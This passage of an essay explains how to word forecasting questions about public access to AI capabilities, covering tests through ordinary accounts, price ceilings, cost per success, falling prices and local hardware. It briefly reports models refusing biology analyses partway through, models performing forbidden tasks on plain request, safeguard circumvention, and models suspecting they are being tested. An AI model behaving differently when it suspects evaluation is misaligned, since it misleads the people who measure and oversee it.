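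The time limit matters because a model can be capable of a task that a subscriber can't finish in time. At Engadget's estimated limits for Astra on the $20 plan, a 90-message task would take a little over five hours at the upper limit and about three and a half days at the lower one. If the question allows a day, the result depends on how much OpenAI lets that subscriber use the model.

The tester also has to run each task to the end. LatchBio found that on most of its biology benchmarks, Fable 5.1 usually refused after it had started the analysis, typically after about four commands. A tester who checked only whether the model agreed to help would have counted those runs as successes.

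There are good reasons not to count capabilities that people obtain by getting around safeguards. The developer may close the loophole the next day, most users wouldn't know how to exploit it, and a resolver would have to break the rules to verify it. If one expert's success were enough, nearly any restricted capability might count as public, and the question would measure the skill of people who attack safeguards.

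For questions about misuse, a capability should count as publicly available if the product completes the task in response to a plain request, even if the terms forbid it. Counting only permitted uses would be too strict, because some models will do forbidden things when a user simply asks. Anthropic's terms, for example, already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models, but the company added classifiers because the people most willing to ignore the ban would otherwise gain the most. For questions about economic use, the terms must also permit the task.

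Testing the public version can be expensive. Vals AI spent $1,481 to run Fable 5.1 on five long AI research tasks, or about $300 each. At that price, 25 tasks would cost about $7,400 and 100 would cost about $29,600. The smaller test is less reliable. A system with a true success rate of 85% would fall short of an 80% pass mark about 16% of the time with 25 tasks and 7% of the time with 100. Most tasks are much cheaper than these, but few forecasting sites would want to pay for a large test on every question.

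A question writer can reduce the cost of testing by naming an independent benchmark that someone already runs on public versions, and by stating how to count refusals and redirected requests. Such a benchmark may not be available for every model. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the tests' secret games. A private tester can accept those terms and use fresh tasks, but may need another set for the next model.

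Even when tested through an ordinary account, a model may also behave differently than it would in normal use if it suspects a test. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did. Tasks that resemble real work should reduce this problem, though probably not eliminate it.

### Tasks that nobody should run

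Some capabilities, such as attacking a real company or designing a pathogen, are too dangerous to test directly for a forecasting question. One alternative is a proxy, a harmless task that needs similar skills. Anthropic has used proxies in its biology evaluations. In one, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. In another, teams of biologists used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams of generalists outperformed all three teams that included specialists.

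Proxies are good evidence of a model's underlying skill but can be bad evidence of what the public version will do. The better the safeguards separate harmless requests from hazardous ones, the more likely the public version is to pass a harmless proxy and refuse the hazardous task it stands for. After the August update, for example, Fable would help someone understand their lab results but still redirected requests about virology, so a test based on lab results would not be useful evidence of whether the public could get help with virology.

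The other alternative is an attestation, in which a qualified evaluator with permission to run the hazardous test publishes only whether the public version passed. Government institutes already do related work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That is useful evidence, but it is Anthropic's account of the researchers' opinion, and a question should require a statement from the evaluator itself.

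The statement also has to identify the version and the date. Safety evaluators often remove safeguards to find out the most a model could do. Much of Anthropic's testing for biological risks used an earlier version of Mythos 5 that lacked the training to refuse harmful requests. A finding that such a version can perform a hazardous task would support a Yes on an existence question. For an access question, the evaluator would have to repeat the test on the version that ordinary customers use, with its safeguards on.

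## Setting a price ceiling

If a question doesn't mention price, a capability would count as publicly available even if each use cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vague wording, such as Manifold's "reasonable cost", leaves the resolver to decide what is reasonable. A price ceiling replaces that judgment with a number, but the question writer still has to specify what that amount should buy.

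### What the money buys

AI companies mostly charge in two ways. Subscribers pay a monthly fee to use the model up to a limit, and API customers pay by the token, a piece of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. A question writer can set the ceiling on either price, or on what a user spends on one attempt at a task, on one success, or in total before getting anything useful.

Suppose five authors choose five different price ceilings: $30 per month, $10 per million tokens, $10 per attempt, $25 per success and $100 in total. A product could meet one of these ceilings and exceed another.

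| Ceiling met | Invented product | Ceiling missed |
|---|---|---|
| $30 a month | A $20 plan with a usage cap of three attempts a month, each with a 20% chance of success | $25 a success (it costs about $33) |
| $10 per million tokens | A model that costs $5 per million tokens and uses 6 million on each attempt | $10 an attempt (it costs $30) |
| $10 an attempt | A model that costs $4 an attempt and succeeds 5% of the time | $25 a success (it costs $80) |
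| $25 a success | A model that costs $20 a success, from a company that sells only prepaid blocks of $500 | $100 in total (it costs $500) |
| $100 in total | A model that costs $40 per million tokens but reliably finishes the job with 200,000 | $10 per million tokens (it costs $40) |

The price per token is the easiest of these to look up but probably the least useful, because the cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it needs. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. A task that requires reading 500,000 tokens and writing 100,000 would therefore cost $4. A rival model at half the price per token would cost $6 for the same task if it needed three times as many tokens.

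For questions about economic use, cost per success is usually the best unit, since a firm will repeat the task many times and has to pay for the failures too. For questions about misuse, total spending matters more. Someone who needs a capability to work only once may not care about the average cost, but they need enough money to cover the total.

### Paying for failures

The expected cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the probability that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $4 and succeeds 20% of the time, a user needs five attempts on average, so the expected cost is $20. But a user with $20 has only a 67% chance of at least one success, and raising that chance above 90% takes 11 attempts, or $44.

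This formula works only if the user can recognise a failure. A programmer can often run the code and see whether it works, but someone who asks for a legal opinion may not be able to tell if it is wrong. After five attempts, they might have one correct opinion and no way to identify it. If an expert can check each answer in ten minutes and charges $60 an hour, checking adds $10 to every attempt, bringing the cost of each to $14. The cost per success is then $14 ÷ 0.2 = $70, of which $50 goes to the expert.

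Each retry must also have a fresh chance of succeeding. A model that always solves 20% of the tasks in a test and never solves the rest has the same average score as one that solves every task 20% of the time. Both cost $20 per success across the whole test. But if the first model fails a user's task, paying for another attempt won't help.

### The price of an Erdős problem

Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, has published unusually complete figures on the cost of failures. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 of the unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 or 72 hours of working time. A computer checks the proofs, so nobody needs to pay an expert to recognise a failure.

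Epoch ran five models, and only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. The other 66 attempts cost at most $300 each, so the whole run cost at most 66 × $300 + $218 + $247 = $20,265, which is close to Epoch's own figure of about $20,000. Dividing that total by two gives an upper bound of about $10,130 per solved problem, roughly 40 times the cost of either successful attempt.

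Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems at a total cost of more than $220,000, or over $44,000 each. The cheapest single solution cost $47. Astra therefore either easily meets the criterion "can solve an open Erdős problem for under $300" or misses it by a factor of 34 or more, depending on whether the cost of failed attempts counts.

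An average success rate can mislead because Astra's results on repeated attempts varied widely by problem. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and another in all four. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and two more in one of three attempts each. It made two to five attempts at most of the remaining problems, and none of those succeeded. A mathematician who cares about one particular problem might pay a few hundred dollars for a solution, or Astra might not solve it at any price.

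Two successes are also too few for a precise estimate. If the 68 problems are a sample of similar ones, a standard 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 0.4% to 10%. That corresponds to a cost of about $3,000 to more than $80,000 per solved problem. A $10,000 ceiling would be a poor choice for this test because luck could easily decide the answer.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that Epoch calculates the cost of each attempt from the model's standard API prices. If a company hasn't published its prices yet, Epoch recalculates the cost once they are available. This is a sensible rule for forecasting questions too, since a developer's internal costs don't show what an ordinary customer would pay. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, and the October release from OpenAI's private model accounted for many of them. Unless OpenAI discloses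 how much computing its failed attempts used, a resolver can't apply a price ceiling to those results.

### From list price to real price

Free tiers meet any ceiling on the monthly price, but their usage limits may make a task take longer. If a free account allows one attempt a day at a 20% success rate, a success takes five days on average. A free tier should count if the tester can finish the task within the question's time limit, using one account. Without the one-account rule, a resolver might have to consider what someone could do with fifty accounts.

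**Usage caps** determine how much use a subscription buys. At Engadget's estimated limits for Astra, a subscriber to the $20 plan could send between 220 and 1,980 messages a month by using up two five-hour allowances on each of 22 working days. Each message would then cost between 1 and 9 cents, and a 90-message task would cost between 91 cents and about $8. These costs can also rise while the fee stays the same. Xataka notes that the credits in paid plans seem to run out faster with each new leading model.

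**Promotional prices** can meet a ceiling for a week and then disappear. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found three prices for one model at launch: the developer's discounted rate, a different first-party price in an aggregator's records, and resellers' prices. Zhu therefore chose one sales channel per provider in advance. A question can do the same and exclude any discount with an end date. It doesn't have to exclude prices that merely seem too low to last, because customers pay the subsidised price whether or not the company profits.

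The question writer also has to specify which day's price counts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks. If a question asks about availability by a deadline, the resolver should use the price on the day of the test, not an average that includes earlier prices.

**Inflation** is safe to ignore in a question that lasts two or three years. If the cost of a task falls by a factor of five every year, adjusting the ceiling for 3% annual inflation brings forward the date on which a $3,000 task reaches $20 by only about three weeks. The adjustment is worth including in longer questions, because a $20 ceiling loses about a quarter of its value in ten years at that rate, and in questions about subscriptions, whose prices may barely move.

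**Exchange rates** can change how a question resolves even when the local price stays the same. Suppose a company charges 2,000 units of a local currency per month. At 80 units to the dollar, this is $25, which is above a $20 ceiling. If the currency weakens to 105 units, the price falls to about $19 and meets the ceiling. The simplest solution is to name one country and set the ceiling in its currency. A question about many countries should at least name the source of the exchange rate and use a monthly average. It should also specify whether the price includes tax, since a 20% sales tax turns a $20 plan into a $24 one.

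### How fast prices fall

A capability that costs more than the ceiling today may meet it next year. Published estimates of the decline in AI prices range from about 40% a year to a factor of 900 a year, mostly because they measure different prices.

Epoch AI's older estimate, which is for token prices, took the record scores that models had set on six benchmarks, found the cheapest model that matched each score at later dates, and fitted a trend to those prices. For example, matching the original GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. The price at a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Using only prices since January 2024 raised the median to 200.

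This analysis left out reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per question because they write long intermediate workings before they answer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by pricing whole benchmark runs. It multiplies the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, using archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It then measures how the cost of reaching a given score changed over time, among models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. That cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The software result is the weakest, with 21 data points from 19 models, compared with 138 points from 93 models for the science test.

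Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figure partly to counting all the tokens, and also to covering a later period and many more models. The rate at which prices fell also depended heavily on the level of performance. On the science test, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores but only 1.7 for the lowest.

Epoch has since priced completed answers too. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, reports that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks fell by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. One example has attracted much of the attention. As Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, recounts, OpenAI's o3 needed about $0.30 a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, while GPT-5.6 Luna needed $0.0004 less than 18 months later. That works out at a factor of more than 80 a year, so it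 is far from typical. (The dates are also doubtful. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, date o3 to January 2025, but OpenAI released only o3-mini that month and o3 itself in April.)

Zhu's estimate is much lower. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with a single capability scale, built from 4,605 benchmark scores, to estimate how the price of a token changed at constant capability between January 2025 and July 2026. The price fell by about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Nearly all of the fall came when new models entered the market at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpassed. The constant-capability price didn't fall from January to July 2026.

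The August version of Zhu's paper also reported a result for the price per completed task, but the November version withdraws it. Zhu's three measures of that price differ on whether it rose or fell, and every interval includes zero. The data can't settle the direction because Artificial Analysis had measured how many tokens each model used per task only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The series also covers only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch found to be the cheapest at some level of performance. The withdrawn result is therefore not evidence against Epoch's figure.

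| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Factor of decline per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest tokens at a fixed score, without reasoning models | Up to early 2025 | 9–900, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024–November 2025 | 5–10 |
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13 |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market, at constant capability | January 2025–July 2026 | 1.7 |
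| Zhu | A completed task | Up to July 2026 | Not established |

Zhu and Epoch differ partly because they track the prices of different models. Epoch tracks the cheapest model that is good enough, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. This can't explain the whole gap, because the price of the cheapest tokens from models in the top quarter of Zhu's scale also fell by only about 57% a year. Prices per token also miss any savings from models that use fewer tokens, and the two cover different periods.

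The estimates of Roodman and of Gundlach and colleagues are the most relevant to a ceiling on cost per success, because a user can choose the cheapest model and pays for every token. Assuming that costs fall by a factor of 5 to 13 a year seems like a reasonable starting point. That may be too fast for real work, since companies can tune their models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much elsewhere.

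### When a cost reaches the ceiling

If a cost falls by the same factor every year, the time until it reaches a ceiling is

t = ln(current cost ÷ ceiling) ÷ ln(yearly factor of decline)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a task that costs $3,000 now and a ceiling of $20. The cost has to fall by a factor of 150, and ln 150 is about 5.01. At a factor of 10 a year, the wait is 5.01 ÷ 2.30, or about 2.2 years.

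| Yearly factor of decline | Time from $3,000 to $20 | Extra wait if the ceiling is $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 years | 5.2 months |
| 10 | 2.2 years | 3.6 months |
| 50 | 1.3 years | 2.1 months |

Choosing $10 rather than $20 therefore moves the expected date by a few months, while uncertainty about the rate of decline moves it by almost two years. It makes sense to choose a round number of the right order of magnitude and put the remaining effort into defining success. With the Erdős problems, for example, a ceiling of $300 per solution is already met if only the cost of successful attempts counts. If the cost of failed attempts counts too, the figure has to fall from about $10,130 to $300, which would take about a year and a half at a factor of 10 a year.

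The constant rate is a simplification. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi* reports that the price decline in Epoch's data slowed from 66% a quarter at the start to 32% after two years, or from a factor of about 75 a year to about 5. If the slowdown were steady, the price of a new $3,000 capability would fall to $20 in about a year and a half. A capability that still cost $3,000 after two years of decline would need another 3.2 years at the slower rate. Forecasters should therefore ask how long ago a model first managed the task, as well as what it costs today.

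New capabilities may also start out more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as each fixed level of performance got cheaper. Suppose a capability arrives a year later than expected and costs three times as much as it would have if it had arrived on time. If prices fall by a factor of 10 a year, it then takes almost six months longer to reach any given ceiling. If it costs 18 times as much, it takes 15 months longer. A low ceiling can therefore put the date of public availability well after the first demonstration.

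All of these calculations require a current cost, which many benchmark results omit. ARC Prize set a good example by publishing a cost with each of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 in its high-compute setting on the earlier ARC-AGI test. A reader who saw only the score would not have known that this capability cost far more than most people could afford.

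With figures like these, a question can require a score of at least 80% at no more than $20 per task. The cost per task is lower than the cost per success. At a score of exactly 80%, $20 per task works out to $25 per success.

### Dollars, incomes and wages

A fixed dollar ceiling is the easiest to check, but it is a heavier burden where incomes are lower. A plan that costs $20 a month takes 0.5% of a $4,000 monthly income and 10% of a $200 one. If the question is about whether people around the world can use a capability, a ceiling of 1% of each country's median monthly income would be fairer. It would be $40 where the median is $4,000 and $2 where it is $200.

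The second country would have to wait longer. A ceiling 20 times lower adds 1.3 years if prices fall by a factor of 10 a year, and 1.9 years if they fall by a factor of 5. The wait may be even longer for subscriptions, because a company can keep charging $20 a month and put better models into the plan. The price of a fixed capability then falls for people who pay by the token, but someone who can afford only $2 a month still can't subscribe.

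Income-based ceilings need more rules because official income figures often appear a year or more late and can describe individuals or households, before or after tax. A practical compromise is to look up the latest figure when the question opens, calculate the ceiling for each country and write the amounts into the resolution criteria. Forecasters then know the exact ceiling, and later revisions to the income figures don't change it.

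For economic use, the obvious comparison is the cost of a person doing the same work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has used this approach to estimate the length of tasks that AI models can complete within limits ranging from a quarter to a thirty-second of the human cost. Redwood modelled success and affordability separately because, as tasks get longer, models fail more often, but the cost of their successes is more likely to be within the limit.

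A ceiling based on the cost of human labor can reverse the answer that a fixed dollar ceiling gives. At $60 an hour, a job that takes a professional 100 hours costs $6,000, so an AI that does it for $3,000 costs half as much but fails a $20 ceiling. A five-minute job costs $5, so an AI that does it for $20 meets the fixed ceiling but costs four times as much as the professional. But the result depends on whose wages the question writer uses. At $6 an hour, the 100-hour job costs $600, and the $3,000 AI is no longer competitive. Human cost also doesn't work for tasks that nobody has done, such as solving the open Erdős problems.

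For most questions about economic use, a dollar ceiling on cost per success is still the best choice, with a limit on the initial outlay so that a large minimum purchase can't hide behind a low average:

> A new customer in the named country can complete the task at an expected cost of no more than $50 per success, and can start for no more than $200. The cost per success includes failed attempts and any checking needed to recognise them. Prices are standard list prices on the day of the test, including tax and excluding discounts that have an end date. For subscriptions, the cost of an attempt is the monthly fee divided by the number of attempts the usage limits allow in a month of working days.

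The Opus example meets the $50 limit if the user can spot failures for free, which makes the cost $20 per success, but not if an expert has to check every answer, which raises it to $70. Astra's result on the Erdős problems cost about 200 times the limit. If the cost of such proofs fell by a factor of 10 a year, as it has for some benchmarks, it would reach $50 in about 2.3 years.

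## Running on a normal consumer computer

A user who pays $50 per success still depends on the company that provides the model. The company can refuse a request, keep a record of it or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 in June 2026. A question can rule out this dependence by requiring the capability to run on the user's own computer.

A downloaded model may still refuse some requests because its developer trained it to. But no separate classifier checks the conversation unless the user installs one, and a skilled user can retrain the model to refuse less. Local models also appeal to some people for more practical reasons. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a 2026 newsletter on local AI, quotes a user who switched to them to escape rate limits and API errors.

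For most questions about economic use, though, running locally is the wrong requirement. People mostly use AI through remote services, and a question that ignored those services would resolve No even if half the country's offices used the tool remotely every day. Running AI locally is also expensive. Nvidia's best gaming graphics card, the RTX 5090, cost $9,400 in the US in October 2026 (TechRadar, *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed*, 2026), enough to pay for a $20 monthly subscription for 39 years.

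As a third option, anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on rented cloud machines, which the model's developer does not control. If a processor with 80 GB of memory rents for $2 an hour, eight cost $16 an hour and can hold a model that would need tens of thousands of dollars of hardware at home. Question writers should probably count rented machines when the question is about misuse, since a criminal can rent a server under a false name. They should not count them when the question is whether regulators can control AI through large computing facilities, because the model is still running in one of those facilities.

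### Does the model fit?

A model's parameters are numbers, and the computer has to hold them in memory. The space they need is

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights with 16 bits per parameter, and users compress them to save space. A 27-billion-parameter model takes 54 GB at 16 bits and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. A model of about 1.05 trillion parameters, such as Mistral Large 4, takes about 525 GB at 4 bits.

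The model also needs memory while it runs, mostly to store data about the text it has read and written so far. Epoch AI has published typical figures for memory use. In practice, 4-bit files average 0.54 bytes per parameter, which brings the smaller model to 14.6 GB. A conversation of 8,000 tokens adds about 7.1 GB, and the supporting software adds about 2.1 GB. The total is 23.8 GB, which just fits in the 24 GB of an RTX 4090, the previous top gaming card. On the same assumptions, an RTX 5090 with 32 GB can hold a model of about 40 billion parameters.

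Long answers need more memory. Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would raise the working memory for text to about 16 GB. The 27-billion-parameter model would then need almost 33 GB and would no longer fit on the RTX 5090, although some techniques can shrink the working memory. A resolver who looked only at the download size would wrongly conclude that the model fits.

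Apple's desktop computers are an alternative to graphics cards because their main processor and graphics processor share one large memory. The cheapest new Mac Studio costs $2,499 and has 36 GB, according to Appleosophy's *Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM now available; starts at $22,299* (2026). That is enough memory for the smaller model, at least in short conversations.

The largest Mac Studio has 512 GB of memory, which is 13 GB too little to hold Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits, even before counting working memory. But owners can link several Macs and pool their memory. Pandey (2026), in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price*, points out that two 256 GB machines cost less than one with 512 GB. Going by Appleosophy's prices, three 256 GB machines could hold the model and would cost about $29,700, or $9,900 each. Holding it on RTX 5090s would take 17 cards and cost about $160,000.

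### Compression and speed

The other way to fit a large model onto one machine is to compress it further. At 3 bits, Mistral Large 4 would take about 394 GB and fit on the 512 GB Mac. But each bit removed halves the number of values a parameter can take, from 16 at 4 bits to 8 at 3 bits and 4 at 2 bits. The software rounds every parameter to one of those values, and the rounding errors can change the model's answers.

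Epoch warns that extreme compression tends to reduce output quality significantly. The loss varies by model and task, so a resolver can't just subtract a standard amount from a published score, and the tester has to run the compressed version. Suppose a model scores 83% uncompressed and 77% at 3 bits, and the question's pass mark is 80%. The weights are public and the uncompressed model passes, but the version that fits on the computer fails.

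Speed depends mainly on how fast the computer can read its own memory. To write one token, it has to read every parameter that the model uses for that token, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Digital Trends' *Apple’s M5 Ultra Mac Studio gets a huge AI boost* (2026) gives bandwidths of up to 614 GB per second for Apple's M5 Max chip and 1,200 GB per second for the M5 Ultra. The M5 Max could therefore generate at most about 45 tokens per second (614 ÷ 13.5) with the 27-billion-parameter model. The table shows how long a 20,000-token answer would take at the theoretical limit. The laptop and the drive are invented examples, and real speeds are lower.

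| Where the weights are | Read speed | 27 billion parameters, 4 bits | 1.05 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Ultra memory | 1,200 GB/s | 4 minutes | 1.8 hours (at 3 bits) |
| M5 Max memory | 614 GB/s | 7 minutes | Doesn't fit |
| Ordinary laptop memory | 100 GB/s | 45 minutes | Doesn't fit |
| Solid-state drive | 10 GB/s | 7.5 hours | 12 days (at 4 bits) |

The right-hand column assumes the model uses all of its parameters for every token, but many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, it would read 25 GB per token at 4 bits, and an M5 Ultra's limit would rise from about 2 tokens per second to 48. The whole model would still need to be in memory, because the next token might use different parameters.

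A definition needs a minimum speed because almost any computer with a big enough drive can run almost any open-weight model, but an answer can take 12 days, as in the last row of the table. A time limit on the whole task is better than a minimum number of tokens per second, since one model may need 2,000 tokens for a task where another needs 20,000.

### Whose computer is normal?

"Normal consumer computer" could mean the median computer in use, a new mid-range laptop, a PC with the best gaming card, or anything an individual can buy. Whether each of the two example models qualifies depends on which definition is used.

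| Meaning | Example | 27 billion parameters, 4 bits | 1.05 trillion parameters, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median computer in use | Gaming PC with 16 GB of main memory and an 8 GB graphics card | Only if split between the two memories, and slowly | No |
| New mid-range laptop | Invented model with 16 GB | No, once other software has its share | No |
| Best gaming card | RTX 5090 with 32 GB | Yes | No |
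| Anything an individual can buy | Three linked 256 GB Mac Studios | Yes | Yes |

In the November 2026 edition of the monthly survey by Steam, an online shop for PC games, 41% of computers had 16 GB of main memory and 37% had 32 GB (IT之家, *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布*, 2026). For graphics memory, 35% had 8 GB, 21% had 12 GB, 17% had 16 GB and 2% had 24 GB. More than half of the respondents therefore had a card with 8 or 12 GB, which is too small to hold 13.5 GB of weights.

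These figures are rough. The share with 16 GB of graphics memory fell by more than 9 percentage points in one month, and gamers can't have replaced their computers that quickly. The survey is optional, and Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) attributes a similar jump in September, which disappeared in October, to an influx of Chinese players. HotHardware suspects that the survey sometimes counts main memory as graphics memory. PC Gamer (2026) reports that Valve, which runs Steam, has also fixed a bug that misreported the memory on some cards.

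A question that relies on the survey should use an average over several months and avoid thresholds close to the current figures. It should also specify "gaming computers", because the survey covers only those. Office computers are probably weaker, about a year behind gaming PCs by solresol's estimates.

For a question about misuse, the writer can reasonably count any computer an individual can buy below a set price, because misuse takes only one determined person. For questions about ordinary users, a new mid-range laptop is a better standard than the median computer, because a resolver can look up what shops sell but would need a survey to find the median.

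### The memory shortage

The amount of memory that a fixed sum buys fell sharply in 2026, which complicates defining a consumer computer by price, the obvious method. When Epoch studied gaming cards in 2025, an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500. By October 2026, about the same money bought an RTX 5080, which cost $2,200 and had half the memory. Under Epoch's assumptions, the largest model that fits would drop from about 40 billion parameters to about 12.5 billion. A capability could therefore become less available on a $2,500 graphics card even as open models improved.

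Apple's prices also rose. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (2026) reports that the 512 GB version cost $9,499 in March 2025 and $22,299 in October 2026. Apple withdrew the option in March 2026 and did not offer it again for about seven months. Under a $10,000 hardware ceiling, this computer would have qualified in March 2025 but not in October 2026.

The main cause is AI. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026) reports that manufacturers are moving production from ordinary memory to the kind that data centres use. It cites a JP Morgan forecast that ordinary memory prices will have risen by 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026. Adjusting a price ceiling for general inflation would hardly help with an increase of that size. The head of Micron, one of the three main manufacturers, expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and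 2028.

Resolvers may disagree even about today's price for an RTX 5090. TechRadar's $9,400 figure comes from TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which uses the cheapest card in stock in each of ten countries. Engadget, using another tracker, reports a price $4,920 above the $1,999 list price, or $6,919. Under an $8,000 ceiling, the card would qualify only by Engadget's figure, so the question has to name its price source.

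The definition should also require that the computer be in stock. TechRadar's *Can Nvidia's RTX 5090 GPU get even more expensive?* reports an unnamed card maker's claim that it couldn't even back-order the parts, although Nvidia denies discontinuing the card. A definition based on "the best gaming card" could refer to a card that hardly anyone can buy.

Today's price is the right one to use for someone deciding whether to adopt a local model, because they would have to pay it. But a regulator may worry about what people run on computers they already own, such as a 512 GB Mac bought in 2025 before the price rose. For that purpose, the ceiling should apply to the computer's original price.

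### How far home computers trail

Epoch's study is the best-known estimate of how long a capability takes to reach a home computer. It found that the best open-weight models that fit on one top gaming graphics card matched the best models overall from roughly 6 to 12 months earlier.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several benchmarks | 6.3 months |
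| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

Epoch first calculated that, at 4 bits, an RTX 4090 could hold a model of up to about 28 billion parameters and an RTX 5090 one of up to about 40 billion. It then collected scores for the best open models below those limits and for the best models of any size. It fitted a straight line to each group's record scores over time and measured the average distance between the two lines in months.

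EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open model from LG that can run on a gaming graphics card, scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025. That was one percentage point below the score OpenAI's o1 had achieved seven months earlier, in December 2024.

Epoch's main caveat is that developers are more likely to tune small open models to specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LMArena fits this explanation, since developers can't prepare as easily for questions that users make up. The first three measures also overlap, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two. Epoch gathered existing scores from leaderboards and developers, apparently without retesting the models at 4 bits, so any quality lost in compression would lengthen the lag further.

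On LMArena, the small models were improving by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for the leading ones. These rates can't both continue indefinitely, because the best model that runs on a gaming card would eventually overtake the best model overall, which is impossible.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that frontier capabilities will probably be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year". "Unrestricted" seems fair, but "widely available" is doubtful. The same page describes models that run on a personal computer as accessible to billions of people, but the study assumes the best gaming card on the market. Few Steam users have nearly as much graphics memory as that card provides, and Steam users probably own better cards than most people.

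The study's data also end in August 2025. More recent estimates mostly cover open-weight models of any size, which may need a server to run. solresol put their lag at 4–8 months in July 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a lag of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities, where the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Both estimates are near the lower end of the 5–22 months that Epoch had estimated before its gaming-card study.

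Getting from a server to a gaming card takes longer. Ahmad Osman predicted in a 2026 talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), that one RTX 5090 would run a model matching GLM-5.2, the previous version, in about 18 months, or by late 2027, and he called this conservative. If GLM-5.2 was also six or seven months behind the closed models, the total lag would be about two years, roughly twice the longest lag on Epoch's four measures. This total is only a rough check because it combines a cyber estimate with one person's forecast, but it falls within solresol's 14–28 months for gaming PCs. It would be unwise to assume that the 2025 figure still holds for long professional tasks.

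Better models can also bring a capability to existing computers. According to *The Hardware Stood Still*, Clement Delangue, head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compared the best open models that fit on Apple's top laptop in May 2024 and May 2026. The laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, but the best model's score on a benchmark index rose from 10 to 47. Forecasters should therefore pay at least as much attention to progress in small models as to new hardware.

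A clause for a question about ordinary buyers could read:

> One person can download the model and complete the task at the stated success rate within 24 hours, using a single computer and no remote model. On the day of the test, the computer is new, complete and in stock for individual buyers in the named country, and costs no more than $3,000 including tax. The tester uses the version of the model that runs on that computer, compressed if necessary.

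At October 2026 prices, the $2,499 Mac Studio would fall within this limit, so a 27-billion-parameter model running on it could qualify if it passed the task. A PC with an RTX 5090 would cost too much, as would any computer with enough memory to hold Mistral Large 4. Running that model from a drive would take too long if the task needed 20,000 tokens.

### Training an AGI at home

Running a finished model takes far less computation than training one. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text. Training a model with 27 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. A graphics card that sustained 100 trillion operations a second would need 51 years to do this, although it could run the finished model in seconds. A forecasting question about whether an AI "works on consumer hardware" therefore needs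 to specify whether the hardware must train the model or only run it.

The Metaculus question *Will an AGI be trained on cheap, accessible hardware before 2040?* (Haiku, 2025) is explicitly about training. Haiku wants to know whether controls on the supply of computing hardware can work. Those controls might fail if a small group could use shop-bought equipment to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person in every area. Haiku's Manifold market of the same title sets out the criteria.

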